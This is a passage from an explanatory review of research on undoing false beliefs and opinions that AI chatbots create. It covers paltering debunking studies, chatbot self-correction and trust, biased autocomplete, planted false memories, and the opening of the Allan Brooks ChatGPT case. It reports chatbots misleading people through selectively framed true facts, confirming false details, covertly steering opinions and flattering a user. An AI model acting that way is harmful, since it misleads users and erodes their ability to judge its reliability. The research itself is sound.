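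Belief still rose, even though only 5.9% of the chatbot's checkable claims were clearly false, down from 22.8% in Study 2. Costello and colleagues think the chatbot was paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. It could stress suggestive facts and omit their context, or place facts side by side so that they seemed to imply a plot. For example, a chatbot could support the chemtrails theory by describing MK Ultra, a real, secret American government programme. The description would be true, but it wouldn't be evidence that aircraft are spraying chemicals today.

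A claim-by-claim rebuttal can correct little here, because most of the individual claims are true. MK Ultra, for example, did happen. The false part is the inference from MK Ultra to chemtrails, and the first chatbot may have left the participant to make that inference herself. Correcting the few wrong details might even make the rest look sound. The same difficulty arises with sycophancy.

The debriefing in Study 3 nevertheless lowered belief considerably. The correcting chatbot had instructions that identified the conclusion the first one had argued for, so it could address that conclusion as well as the individual claims. The notice may also have made participants suspicious of the whole conversation. In a deployed system, an automated check that rated each sentence for accuracy would probably pass a transcript like this, so no correction would follow.

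Suppose the woman on warfarin had asked about ibuprofen and the assistant had replied that shops sell it without a prescription and that many people take it for sore knees. Both statements are true, but she could easily conclude from them that ibuprofen is safe for her. To undo that belief, the assistant has to identify the false conclusion and add what it left out: "What I said about ibuprofen was accurate, but it made the drug sound safe for you, and it isn't. I should have told you that taking it with warfarin can cause serious bleeding." Finding such an error requires asking what a reasonable user would believe after reading the whole answer, which is harder than checking each sentence.

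### When the facts are not yet known

An assistant may also have misled someone about an event that nobody fully understands yet. Conspiracy theories often spread in the first days after a crisis, before investigators have published much. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested debunking under these conditions after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. They recruited 472 people with conspiratorial beliefs about the Trump assassination attempt and 1,042 with such beliefs about Kirk's killing, mostly about a week after each event.

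In both experiments, conversations with a debunking chatbot, which ran on Google's Gemini, lowered belief by about 7 points more than a chat about cats and dogs did. The effect was smaller than for older theories, but still substantial given how little information the chatbot had. When almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, the chatbot relied less on facts and more on urging caution, asking what evidence would settle the matter and directing people to credible sources. More information was available after Kirk's death, and the chatbot's approach was closer to the one it used for older theories.

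These results support having an assistant say what it doesn't know when it has no true explanation to offer. The fire experiments did not test this approach. A chatbot that openly emphasised the unknowns lowered belief but did not increase trust in the official explanation of the Trump shooting, perhaps because there hardly was one. Participants' beliefs were also only days old, which may have made them easier to change.

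The researchers gave another group a fixed list of 15 facts about the event, with citations to news organisations. The list lowered belief only about 1 point more than the chat about cats and dogs. Since a single tailored message worked well in *Just the Facts*, the list probably failed more because it didn't address each person's own reasons than because it wasn't a conversation. This reading is tentative because the two results come from different experiments and different kinds of theories, but it suggests that a developer should not expect much from posting one general correction for everyone.

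The correcting system can also be seriously wrong about recent events. In 34 conversations, Gemini wrongly told participants that Kirk had not been murdered, possibly because the killing was too recent to appear in its training data. Excluding these conversations did not substantially change the immediate results, but those participants were given a new false claim during the correction. By contrast, a professional fact-checker who examined 128 claims from the 2024 conversations about older theories rated 127 true and one misleading. An assistant that corrects itself about recent news should look up current sources first and show them to the user.

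### Spotting the next falsehood

The correcting chatbot in the persuasion experiments also had instructions to give participants critical thinking tools for the future, but none of the ratings tested whether it succeeded. A correction that taught people to recognise falsehoods would be especially valuable to a developer because it could protect users against errors that nobody has found yet.

Debunking one theory does seem to make people slightly less receptive to others. In the 2024 paper that now carries the expression of concern, average belief in a set of 15 other theories fell by about 3 points and was still 2.5 points lower two months later. The experiments on unfolding events gave mixed results. Two months after discussing the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had talked with the debunking chatbot were less likely to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden.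 The Kirk experiment had no significant effect on conspiracy beliefs about a later attack on a church. Those participants scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs a month later, but the difference was not significant after the researchers adjusted for who had returned for the follow-up.

Someone who had started to doubt everything would also believe less in conspiracy theories, so lower belief doesn't show that people have become better at telling truth from falsehood. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) tested that ability directly. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news headlines with images were real or fake. In each session they rated some items alone, discussed those items with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, rated them again, and then judged new items without help.

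The chatbot raised people's accuracy on the items they discussed with it by about 21 percentage points. On the new items that followed, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. They became worse at recognising fakes, while their accuracy on real news stayed about the same. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, also fell by 6.8 points over the month, but this drop was not statistically significant.

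The study gives no sign that people learned to detect falsehoods from seeing them corrected. The evidence that the chatbot damaged this ability is weaker, because every participant used it and there was no comparison group to show how accuracy would have changed without it. Rani and colleagues note that accuracy dropped mainly right after people used the chatbot, and that tiredness or short-term dependence may explain part of the drop.

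Participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at recognising fakes on their own, while those whose chatbot gave the answer at the start tended to be worse. While participants still had the chatbot's help, guiding questions were linked to slightly lower accuracy. These are exploratory correlations from a small sample, and more skilled participants may have prompted the chatbot to ask more questions. If the pattern is real, an assistant has to choose between correcting a belief quickly and helping the user learn to check the next one. When the false belief is about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, the assistant should give the answer first and ask questions later.

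## A social chatbot that corrected its own mistake

In the conspiracy-theory experiments, a separate copy of the model corrected what the first chatbot had claimed. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, a 2026 experiment by Biswadeep Sen and Yi-Chieh Lee, compared correction from outside with correction by the chatbot that made the error. It measured how far people changed their minds and how much they trusted the chatbot afterwards.

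### Drew, Dr. Kerry and the web page

Sen and Lee recruited 120 adults online and divided them into three groups of 40. Each participant chatted for about 15 minutes with Drew, a chatbot the researchers described as friendly and interested in getting to know people. Drew asked how their day was going and what they liked to eat, and said its favourite cuisine was Italian. The conversation then turned to health, and Drew made a false statement. The falsehoods were that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron and that people who have trouble falling asleep should stay in bed. Nobody had warned participants that Drew might be wrong.

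Participants rated their belief in the statement from 1 to 7, made more small talk with Drew and then received a correction. Drew corrected itself in one group, an "expert" chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected Drew in another, and the third group read the correction on a web page. The corrections were refutations rather than simple retractions. The chatbots asked participants for their reasoning, challenged it with evidence and invited them to reflect.

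The table shows the average fall in belief and the average ratings of Drew afterwards, all on seven-point scales.

| Who gave the correction | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| A web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The falls in belief did not differ significantly, but this does not show that the corrections were equally effective. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads suggests that the effect of Dr. Kerry's correction could plausibly have been anywhere from about 0.7 points smaller than Drew's to about a point larger. The differences in trust were significant, at about 0.6 standard deviations. After admitting a mistake, Drew was rated almost as high on expertise as Dr. Kerry, who scored 5.59.

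Participants often took self-correction as a sign of honesty. One said it showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". When someone else corrected Drew, its earlier friendliness could count against it. One participant suspected that Drew had been "super friendly to cover up" a lie.

### How much trust Drew lost

Sen and Lee conclude that self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. Their design can't establish this, because they asked about trust only at the end, when every participant had learned of a mistake. Participants in all three groups may have lost trust in Drew, and those who saw it correct itself may just have lost less. Sen and Lee acknowledge that some people in the self-correction group did not fully regain their trust in Drew.

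It is also unclear why outside correction left Drew with lower ratings. Drew never acknowledged its mistake in those groups, so participants may have marked it down for its silence. The study could have tested this with another group in which Dr. Kerry pointed out the error and Drew then admitted it. That result would be useful to developers, who will often learn of errors from outside and could still have the assistant acknowledge them.

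In a different experiment, correcting their own mistakes did not protect human advisers from a loss of trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with an adviser who, in some versions, overlooked an invalid choice. The adviser corrected the mistake alone, asked an AI tool to check the schedule, or had the tool step in automatically. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule, but people trusted advisers who had made an error less than those who hadn't. The method of correction made no significant difference, and the drop in trust was, if anything, largest when the adviser worked alone. People may judge a professional adviser's mistake more harshly than a friendly chatbot's, so this doesn't contradict the result for Drew, but it is a reason not to assume that self-correction always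 preserves trust.

### Users who had told Drew more about themselves

Sen and Lee also asked participants how connected they felt to Drew, including how much they had told it about themselves. In the self-correction group, people who reported disclosing more changed their minds more, with a correlation of 0.38. The correlation was −0.12 when Dr. Kerry gave the correction and −0.02 when it came from a web page. Everyone had made the same kind of small talk with Drew, so talkative people don't seem to be easier to correct in general.

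The researchers' explanation is that a user's relationship with a chatbot helps a correction only when that chatbot makes the correction. Participants who felt close to Drew seemed to consider its reasons, and some took its admission of error as a kind of openness in return for their own. One participant, who felt the same about Drew as about a pencil eraser, treated the correction as an unsupported claim.

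The evidence for this idea is thin. The reported statistics imply that the analyses covered about 102 people, not 120, with about 33 in the self-correction group. With so few people, the true correlation in that group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64. The observed correlation differed significantly from the one in Dr. Kerry's group, but only just (p = 0.045). The same test against the web-page group, calculated from the reported correlations, gives p = 0.09, which is not significant. In a separate model, the link between disclosure and belief change did depend significantly on who gave the correction (p = 0.028).

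Sen and Lee also report that four measures of the relationship together explained 82.5% of the variation in belief change in the self-correction group. That is surprisingly high, since a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to about 15%. The published numbers are consistent with a regression without a constant term, which measures variation from zero instead of from the group's average, so it can give a high percentage even when the predictors explain little. If they used one, the usual measure would give about 30%. As a check, the researchers compared all 126 models that used three or four predictors from a list of eight, and found the same two measures of connection in all the best ones. But every model used the same 33 or so people, so the comparison can't show whether the pattern would hold for others.

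The direction of causation is also uncertain. Participants seem to have answered questions about their connection with Drew after the correction, so people who found the correction convincing may have felt closer to Drew as a result. A stronger test would be to randomly assign participants to either a personal or a businesslike conversation before the error.

### What the fall in belief leaves out

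Participants first rated their belief after Drew's false statement, so the study can't show what share of the statement's effect the correction undid. Average belief in the self-correction group fell by 2.79 points. That would be about 140% of the effect if the statement had raised belief by 2 points, but about 70% if it had raised belief by 4 points.

The rise in false belief may well have been small, because the researchers chose common health misconceptions. Many participants had probably heard that spinach is full of iron long before they talked to Drew. If so, part of the later fall came from correcting an older belief, which is weak evidence of how well an assistant can undo a belief it created. The study also can't show how much influence the false claims still had after the correction, because no group heard the truth from the start.

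People who believed the false statement more strongly also changed more, with a correlation of 0.50. Much of this correlation comes from the limits of the rating scale, so it is weak evidence that firm beliefs are easier to correct. Someone who rates a statement at 2 can lower that rating by only one point, while someone who rates it at 7 can lower it by six.

The experiment lasted one session and had no follow-up. Corrections to other false claims have lost about half their effect within a month, and the same could have happened here. Participants also saw Drew correct itself only once. Sen and Lee cite research on robots in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises did not fully restore trust after repeated failures. A user who has seen an assistant retract five answers may stop admiring its honesty and start doubting its next answer.

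As in most experiments on corrections, the researchers had chosen the falsehood themselves, so Drew didn't have to find its own mistake.

### The corrections dilemma

News organisations have faced a similar choice for much longer. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) tested how belief and trust change when an outlet retracts a story. Unlike the experiment with Drew, this one included a group that saw no correction and measured trust before as well as after.

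The 2,862 participants, all in the United States, saw a simulated Twitter feed. It included a tweet from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a man who had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State group. The tweet was based on a real news story that the CBC and *The New York Times* had both retracted. Participants then saw a second feed, which contained a retraction by the CBC, someone else's tweet questioning the story, both, or neither. The table compares each group with people who saw neither, on four-point scales.

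| What participants saw | Change in accuracy of belief | Change in trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| The CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| Outside criticism | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, criticism first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

About 63% of people who saw no correction thought the claim was accurate, compared with 19% of those who saw the retraction. The retraction also lowered trust in the CBC, which is the dilemma in the paper's title. Trust fell by only 0.12 standard deviations, while accuracy rose by 0.91. But corrections lowered trust most among people who trusted the news media most, so an assistant with loyal users may lose more trust by correcting itself.

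The CBC's retraction worked far better than the outside criticism, but the comparison isn't quite fair. The CBC admitted that its reporting had fallen short, while the critic only asked why news organisations had relied on such a source. Dr. Kerry and the web page were much more definite about Drew's error, which may be why outside correction worked as well as self-correction in the Drew experiment.

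The two studies make different comparisons, which may explain why they also seem to disagree about trust. Everyone who met Drew learned about an error, and the study varied who told them. Freitag and colleagues compared people who learned about an error with people who didn't. An assistant that corrects itself could therefore keep less trust than one that stays silent, but more than one whose error somebody else reveals. The CBC's experience doesn't support the second part, however. Its trust rating fell at least as much after its own retraction as after outside criticism, and retracting before the criticism gave it no measurable protection.

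A developer that cares mainly about its reputation therefore has a reason to say nothing about an error that nobody else has noticed, even though its users would go on believing something false. Outside criticism did not fully solve this problem, since about 53% of the people who saw only that criticism still believed the story.

### Trust in an assistant that is still unreliable

Keeping a user's trust has benefits. If the woman on warfarin stops trusting her assistant altogether, she may ignore its correction about ibuprofen, or close the app and miss later corrections. But Drew was no more reliable after its correction than before. The researchers had planned both the error and the correction, so the participant who thought Drew had learned and updated its sources was mistaken. An assistant that corrects itself in one conversation can still give the next user the same wrong answer.

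To decide how far to rely on an assistant, users need to know when it has been wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot that had been told to argue for particular answers. In one experiment, the chatbot was either right in all of the first four conversations or wrong in all four. It then argued against a correct answer that the participant was confident in. When participants had seen the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave in to the chatbot that had always been right and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ significantly.

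An assistant's correction is feedback of this kind, and often the only such feedback a user gets. If the assistant delivers it so gracefully that the user trusts the next answer just as much, the user has learned the truth about one claim but little about how reliable the assistant is. The 67% also shows that a good reputation can be dangerous, because participants who had good reason to trust the chatbot were the most likely to follow it when it was wrong.

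Sen and Lee recommend that designers build rapport with users so that later corrections work better. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, a 2026 study from Penn State University, suggests that a conversational style also makes the original errors more believable. In the study, 477 people asked a health assistant a question and received false information. Those who got a more conversational version found it more credible. One of the falsehoods was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy, according to the university's account of the study (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

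Rapport could therefore do more harm than good even if it makes errors and corrections more persuasive by the same amount, because an assistant corrects only the errors that someone finds. Suppose an assistant makes 100 errors and corrects 20 of them. If a friendlier style increases belief in each error by 5 points and makes each correction reduce that belief by an extra 5 points, the style adds 500 points of false belief and removes 100.

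Liao and Sundar also tested ways to encourage checking. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it before continuing, some could click if they wanted to, and some had no such option. Nearly half of those given the choice checked the answer. Trust fell only among people who clicked, so a warning on its own did little. People who choose to check may be more sceptical to begin with, but that can't explain the drop in trust among those who had to check. Because the assistant misinformed everyone, the study can't show whether checking helps people tell good answers from bad ones or just makes them doubt both.

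A checking tool may also miss the people who need it most. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong about half of them, and let them look things up elsewhere. Eighty-two people used ordinary websites to check every question, and 63 never did. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check and more likely to accept wrong answers. Participants also agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm and used emojis. Visiting a larger number of ordinary websites didn't predict better accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which sources conflict.

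Ideally, the woman on warfarin believes the correction and becomes more careful about the assistant's other advice on medicines. She has no reason to doubt its help with recipes. The assistant could encourage this by saying, "I was wrong about ibuprofen, and I could be wrong about other medicines too. Please check with your pharmacist before you take anything new with warfarin, even if I have told you it's safe." It should also recheck any other medicines it has approved for her.

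An explanation like this needn't put her off. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, 2025) reports an experiment in which 162 people generally preferred chatbot apologies that explained the error to routine or sympathetic ones, although this varied with the person and the kind of mistake. The study measured which apologies people liked, but a developer would need to know whether the woman asks her pharmacist the next time the assistant tells her that a medicine is safe.

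## False memories and shifted opinions that users did not notice

Everyone in the experiment with Drew knew which claim was being corrected. But an AI system can also change what people think without their noticing, and they may then have no particular claim in mind to give up. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) found that telling such people about the influence afterwards did not reduce it. Their two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total, are the clearest example of debriefing failing in research on AI systems.

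### Essays written with a biased autocomplete

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing. One group wrote without help, and a second used an autocomplete tool based on GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set to favour testing. As people in the second group typed, the tool offered phrases of about 24 words that they could accept. A third group had no autocomplete but read a fixed list of the tool's arguments before writing. Afterwards, everyone gave their opinion of standardised testing in a survey that also asked about unrelated topics to disguise its purpose.

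In *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), people who wrote with the autocomplete tool ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. The fixed list had a weaker effect. The tool's effect was about 12% of the scale's range, close to the rise of 12 to 14 points out of 100 that chatbots produced by openly arguing for a conspiracy theory.

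About 30% of the people with the tool accepted none of its suggestions, and their opinions shifted too. This comparison is weaker than the main one because people who reject every suggestion may differ from the average person who writes alone. It still suggests that a developer measuring the tool's influence should not count only the suggestions users accepted.

The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The tool now ran on GPT-4. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty typed "In my view", and the tool continued that the penalty should be illegal because the American constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. The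 opinions of people who used the tool again moved towards its side, while those of people who wrote alone did not shift.

Roughly three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that the tool had influenced them.

The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and debriefed others right afterwards. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that they told people "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased". Science News compares the wording to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Neither message noticeably reduced the shift, although this result cannot rule out a small benefit.

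In an earlier experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). A biased writing assistant changed both their posts and the opinions they reported afterward. But these experiments measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the shift may not last.

The effect may also be much smaller in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One of these secretly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. It moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. The essay experiments made everyone write about the disputed topic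 with the tool running, which few people do in a normal week. A biased assistant might therefore do most harm to people who use it to write about one subject at length, such as students and campaigners.

### Why the opinion seems to be the writer's own

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the shift had something to do with writing, because the tool led people to write more one-sided essays. She named three ways this could change an opinion. People may feel discomfort when their view conflicts with what they have just written, and relieve it by adjusting the view (cognitive dissonance). They may treat their own essay as evidence of what they think (self-perception). Or the tool's arguments may be the ones that come to mind when they give their opinion in the survey (biased scanning).

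Each of these explanations would call for a different correction. If people infer their opinions from what they write, they should trust that inference less once they learn that software prompted some of their sentences. Learning this should also reduce dissonance, because it gives them an excuse for what they wrote. It does little about biased scanning, because people who learn that the arguments were one-sided still haven't heard the missing ones. The debriefing's failure therefore fits biased scanning best. It could also fit the other two if participants didn't believe that the tool had affected their writing, and most said it hadn't. The experiments were not designed to distinguish between these explanations.

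Biased scanning resembles what happened to the firefighter students, who kept the reasons they had thought of themselves after learning that the cases were invented. When people write with AI suggestions, the reasons come partly from the tool, but writers can make them their own. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes writers who personalised the suggested text, working its framing into their own tone, experiences and reasoning. The study was not designed to show cause and effect.

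Expertise may not protect people from being influenced without noticing. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference to analyse data with an AI coding agent and recommend a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The specialists chose that option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's talking points, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They mostly remembered their decisions accurately, and over half felt that the recommendation was more theirs than the agent's. Some may have known that an argument came from the agent and seen no need to say so. Either way, a developer would have learned little about the agent's influence by interviewing them.

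### Remembering a car that wasn't there

People can also lose track of where a factual detail came from, which psychologists call source confusion. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 200 people a silent video of an armed robbery and divided them into four groups. One group answered no questions about the video before the memory test. The other three answered 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these groups got the questions in a written survey, another from a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third from a chatbot based on GPT-4 that commented on their answers.

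One question was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. When a participant said yes, the GPT-4 chatbot confirmed the answer and added that the camera had probably filmed the car. None of the robbers had a tattoo, but when another participant said they weren't sure whether any did, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

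The researchers tested everyone's memory the same day and again a week later. The table shows the average percentage of the five false details that people said they had seen.

| How people were questioned | Same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

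The false memories from the GPT-4 chatbot were as common after a week as on the first day, and people held them more confidently than the group that was asked no questions held theirs. The gap between the two groups shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4 because false memories became more common in the other groups. One likely reason is that the first memory test asked everyone whether they had seen the robbers arrive by car. A week later, people who had seen the car mentioned only in that question may have thought they remembered it from the video. By then, the rate of false memories in the GPT-4 chatbot group no longer differed significantly from the rate in the written survey group.

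In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect on memories of a text. Each of 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Some then read an honest or misleading AI summary, others discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot, and the rest did neither. Finally, they saw ten points from the article and five false ones, and judged whether each had appeared in it.

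People who talked with the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest true ones. They were also less confident about their true memories than people in the honest groups. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that the misleading summary also increased false memories. But Hedrih (2026) writes in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* that this increase was too small to distinguish from chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

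In both studies, the researchers told the chatbot to mislead people, so the results don't show how often an ordinary assistant plants false memories. A sycophantic assistant could have a similar effect by confirming a detail a user has misremembered. Neither study tested whether a correction would remove the false memories.

### When there is no claim to take back

Most corrections name a false claim and withdraw it. This works poorly if the user doesn't remember the claim, or remembers it as something she saw for herself. "People don't usually question their own memory," Pataranutaporn says in MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it*.

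Suppose the assistant asks the woman on warfarin, "Where your leaflet says ibuprofen is fine for a few days, does it give a maximum dose?" The leaflet doesn't say that. She says she isn't sure, and they discuss doses. Two weeks later, she remembers reading in the leaflet that ibuprofen is fine for a few days. The assistant then tells her, "I was wrong to say that ibuprofen is safe for you." She may accept this completely and keep taking ibuprofen, because she thinks her information came from the leaflet. She could even stop trusting the assistant altogether without changing her mind about ibuprofen.

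A better correction would address both the memory and its source: "You may remember reading in your leaflet that ibuprofen is fine for a few days. I suggested that in a question two weeks ago, and it was wrong. This is what the leaflet says about ibuprofen." If the assistant still has the conversation, it can check how it phrased the question, which a human interviewer might have forgotten. It should claim only what the record shows, since the user may also have read something similar elsewhere. This correction is untested, but it follows from the nature of the error.

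When biased autocomplete shifts a user's opinion, it is even harder to identify what to correct. A woman who wrote an essay against the death penalty may have seen a dozen suggestions, accepted three and reworded two. If she learns that the tool was biased, she can believe it and still see no reason to change her opinion, because she thinks she reached it herself.

### Debriefings that did work

Psychologists have usually had more success removing false memories that they planted themselves. A week before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, Gillian Murphy and colleagues showed people four true news stories about the campaign and two invented ones, including one about illegal posters. Many people said they remembered the invented events. In the debriefing, the researchers told participants that "the stories below were invented by the researchers and never happened" and showed each invented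 story again with the word "FALSE" in front of it.

Six months later, *Fool Me Twice* (Murphy, Loftus and colleagues, 2020) retested 630 of these people and tested 474 new recruits who had never seen the invented stories. The share of returning participants who falsely remembered the poster story had fallen from 24% to 14%, compared with 21% of the new recruits. People who had been deceived and then debriefed were therefore less likely to report this false memory than people who had never been deceived.

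The specific retraction may not explain the whole effect. Both groups also saw a new invented story about Facebook apologising for foreign interference, and 9% of returning participants claimed to remember it, compared with 16% of new recruits. That is the same seven-point gap as for the poster story, although nobody had debunked the Facebook story. Returning participants knew that these researchers invented news, so they may have become more suspicious of everything in the survey. They were also less likely than new recruits to remember a true story about the Pope's reaction to the vote, though not a better-known one about a memorial in Dublin. If suspicion explains the whole gap, the retraction only cancelled the effect of the earlier exposure, which would still be a full success by the standard of residual influence.

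In *Debriefing works*, Greene and Murphy (2023) tested people after one week, because a false story can fade on its own within six months. Their 1,547 participants had read invented stories about COVID-19, such as a report that drinking coffee protected people from severe symptoms, and had then received a detailed debriefing. False memories and beliefs about the stories declined, as did the stories' small effects on what people planned to do. One story, about privacy concerns with a contact-tracing app, had reduced people's intention to download the app by about 5%. Greene and Murphy debriefed everyone because they did not want to leave people misinformed during a pandemic, so they had no undebriefed group for comparison, and some of the decline could be ordinary forgetting.

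Debriefing can also undo much richer false memories. In *Unringing the bell*, Greene, Ryan and colleagues (2024) report that it succeeded after a study in which researchers used details from participants' relatives to help plant vivid memories of events that never happened.

A person may stop believing that an event happened and still seem to remember it, as many adults remember seeing Santa Claus. In *Creating Non-Believed Memories for Recent Autobiographical Events*, Clark, Nash and colleagues (2012) had people imitate simple actions and later showed them doctored videos in which they appeared to perform others. After a debriefing, people believed less strongly that they had performed the extra actions, but they still had something like a memory of them. Murphy and colleagues describe another experiment in which 40% of the people who had formed a false childhood memory kept such a "non-believed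 memory" after the debriefing.

This is a tolerable result for a developer, because people act more on what they believe than on what they seem to remember. The woman on warfarin might still picture the sentence in her leaflet while knowing that it isn't there. But the memory might become convincing again if she forgets the debriefing, so it would help to keep the real passage where she can check it.

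### Wording, detail and outcome

By Naaman's account, Williams-Ceci and colleagues' debriefing told people that the tool had been biased, whereas Murphy and Greene's successful debriefings identified each false story and said that it had never happened. Greene and Murphy write that a general debriefing is typically insufficient, and general warnings about misinformation had no effect on memories, beliefs or plans in their original study. The debriefing that reversed belief in conspiracy theories was also specific, with the second chatbot rebutting the first one's claims one by one.

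General wording could therefore explain much of the failure with autocomplete. Such wording is common. Fewer than a quarter of the misinformation papers from a six-year period reported a specific debriefing, according to research that Greene and Murphy cite. *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments* adds that there is little evidence on whether debriefings work at all, even though American ethics boards require them.

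A more specific debriefing would have been harder to write for the essays than for the invented news stories. An invented news story is a single item with a headline, so a participant can disregard all of it. The autocomplete suggestions were different for each writer and mixed with the writer's own sentences. Many were also legitimate arguments, so the researchers could not have labeled them "FALSE".

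The studies also measured different things. Murphy and Greene mainly asked whether people remembered an event or thought a story was true. Participants who learn that researchers made up the event have a decisive reason to answer no, but learning that an autocomplete tool favoured one side gives them no comparable reason to change their rating from 4 to 3 on whether the death penalty should be illegal.

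An experiment could distinguish these explanations. After people wrote with a biased tool, some would get the general notice, and others would see every suggestion the tool had shown them and the strongest arguments it had left out. The researchers would repeat this with a tool that planted false facts. If the detailed version worked for both facts and opinions, the wording was the main problem. If it worked only for facts, opinions are harder to restore. A third version worth testing would show the warning next to the suggestions as people write, because Dolan reports that Williams-Ceci's team wonders whether people need to see it there.

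### Restoring an opinion

Even a perfectly effective debriefing would need a correct value to return the user's view to, and an opinion may not have one. The woman's belief in the ibuprofen claim should fall close to zero because the claim is false, but there is no similar basis for saying that her opinion of the death penalty should be 2.8.

One possible target is her earlier opinion, which the second autocomplete experiment recorded. If she was at 3 before writing and 3.5 afterwards, a return to 3 would count as 100% undone. But 3 was her opinion before she had thought about the subject, and she could reasonably have changed her mind while writing without autocomplete. The constitutional argument is also a real one, and if it was new to her, she may be right to give it some weight.

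The average shift is harder to defend because the researchers chose which side the tool would take. If they had chosen the other side, the same people would probably have moved the other way. So the participants as a group were not responding to the balance of arguments, even if each could give a sensible reason for their view. The people who wrote alone are a fair comparison for the group's average, but that comparison can't show what any one person would have concluded without the tool.

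A developer who discovers such a bias could tell users which side the tool favoured on which topic, show them the suggestions they saw, and give the best arguments on the other side. For the woman's essay, the developer might write: "While you were writing about the death penalty, our suggestions mostly supported abolishing it. Here are the ones you saw and the main arguments they left out." She can then decide for herself whether 3.5 is still right. The developer should not try to push each user's opinion back to an earlier number, because that would be a second attempt to steer it. If a suggestion included a false statement, such as an invented statistic about executions, the developer should correct it as it would any other factual error.

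To do this, the developer needs a record of every suggestion shown to each user, including those the user rejected. Many writing tools handle private emails and documents, so keeping such a record for long creates a privacy risk. Without the record, the developer could send only a general notice, much like the one that failed.

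## Allan Brooks and ChatGPT: a false belief built over three weeks

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Canada, could later say exactly what ChatGPT had led him to believe, unlike the people who didn't notice that a biased autocomplete tool had changed their opinions. He thought that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. He believed this for about three weeks in May 2025 and acted on it. No ethics board would approve an experiment like this, so the case is useful even though it involves only one person.

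The most detailed account here is Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), part of Brooks's lawsuit against OpenAI. It gives only Brooks's side, and its claims about OpenAI's motives are for a court to decide, but it quotes many of the messages. Nolan's *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation shows how quickly* (2025) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, separately studied the whole exchange of about a million words.

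### From pi to broken encryption

Brooks had used ChatGPT since 2023 for emails, recipes and everyday questions. In May 2025 he asked it to explain pi in simple terms, and it did so correctly. The conversation then moved to number theory and physics. When he remarked that current methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful".

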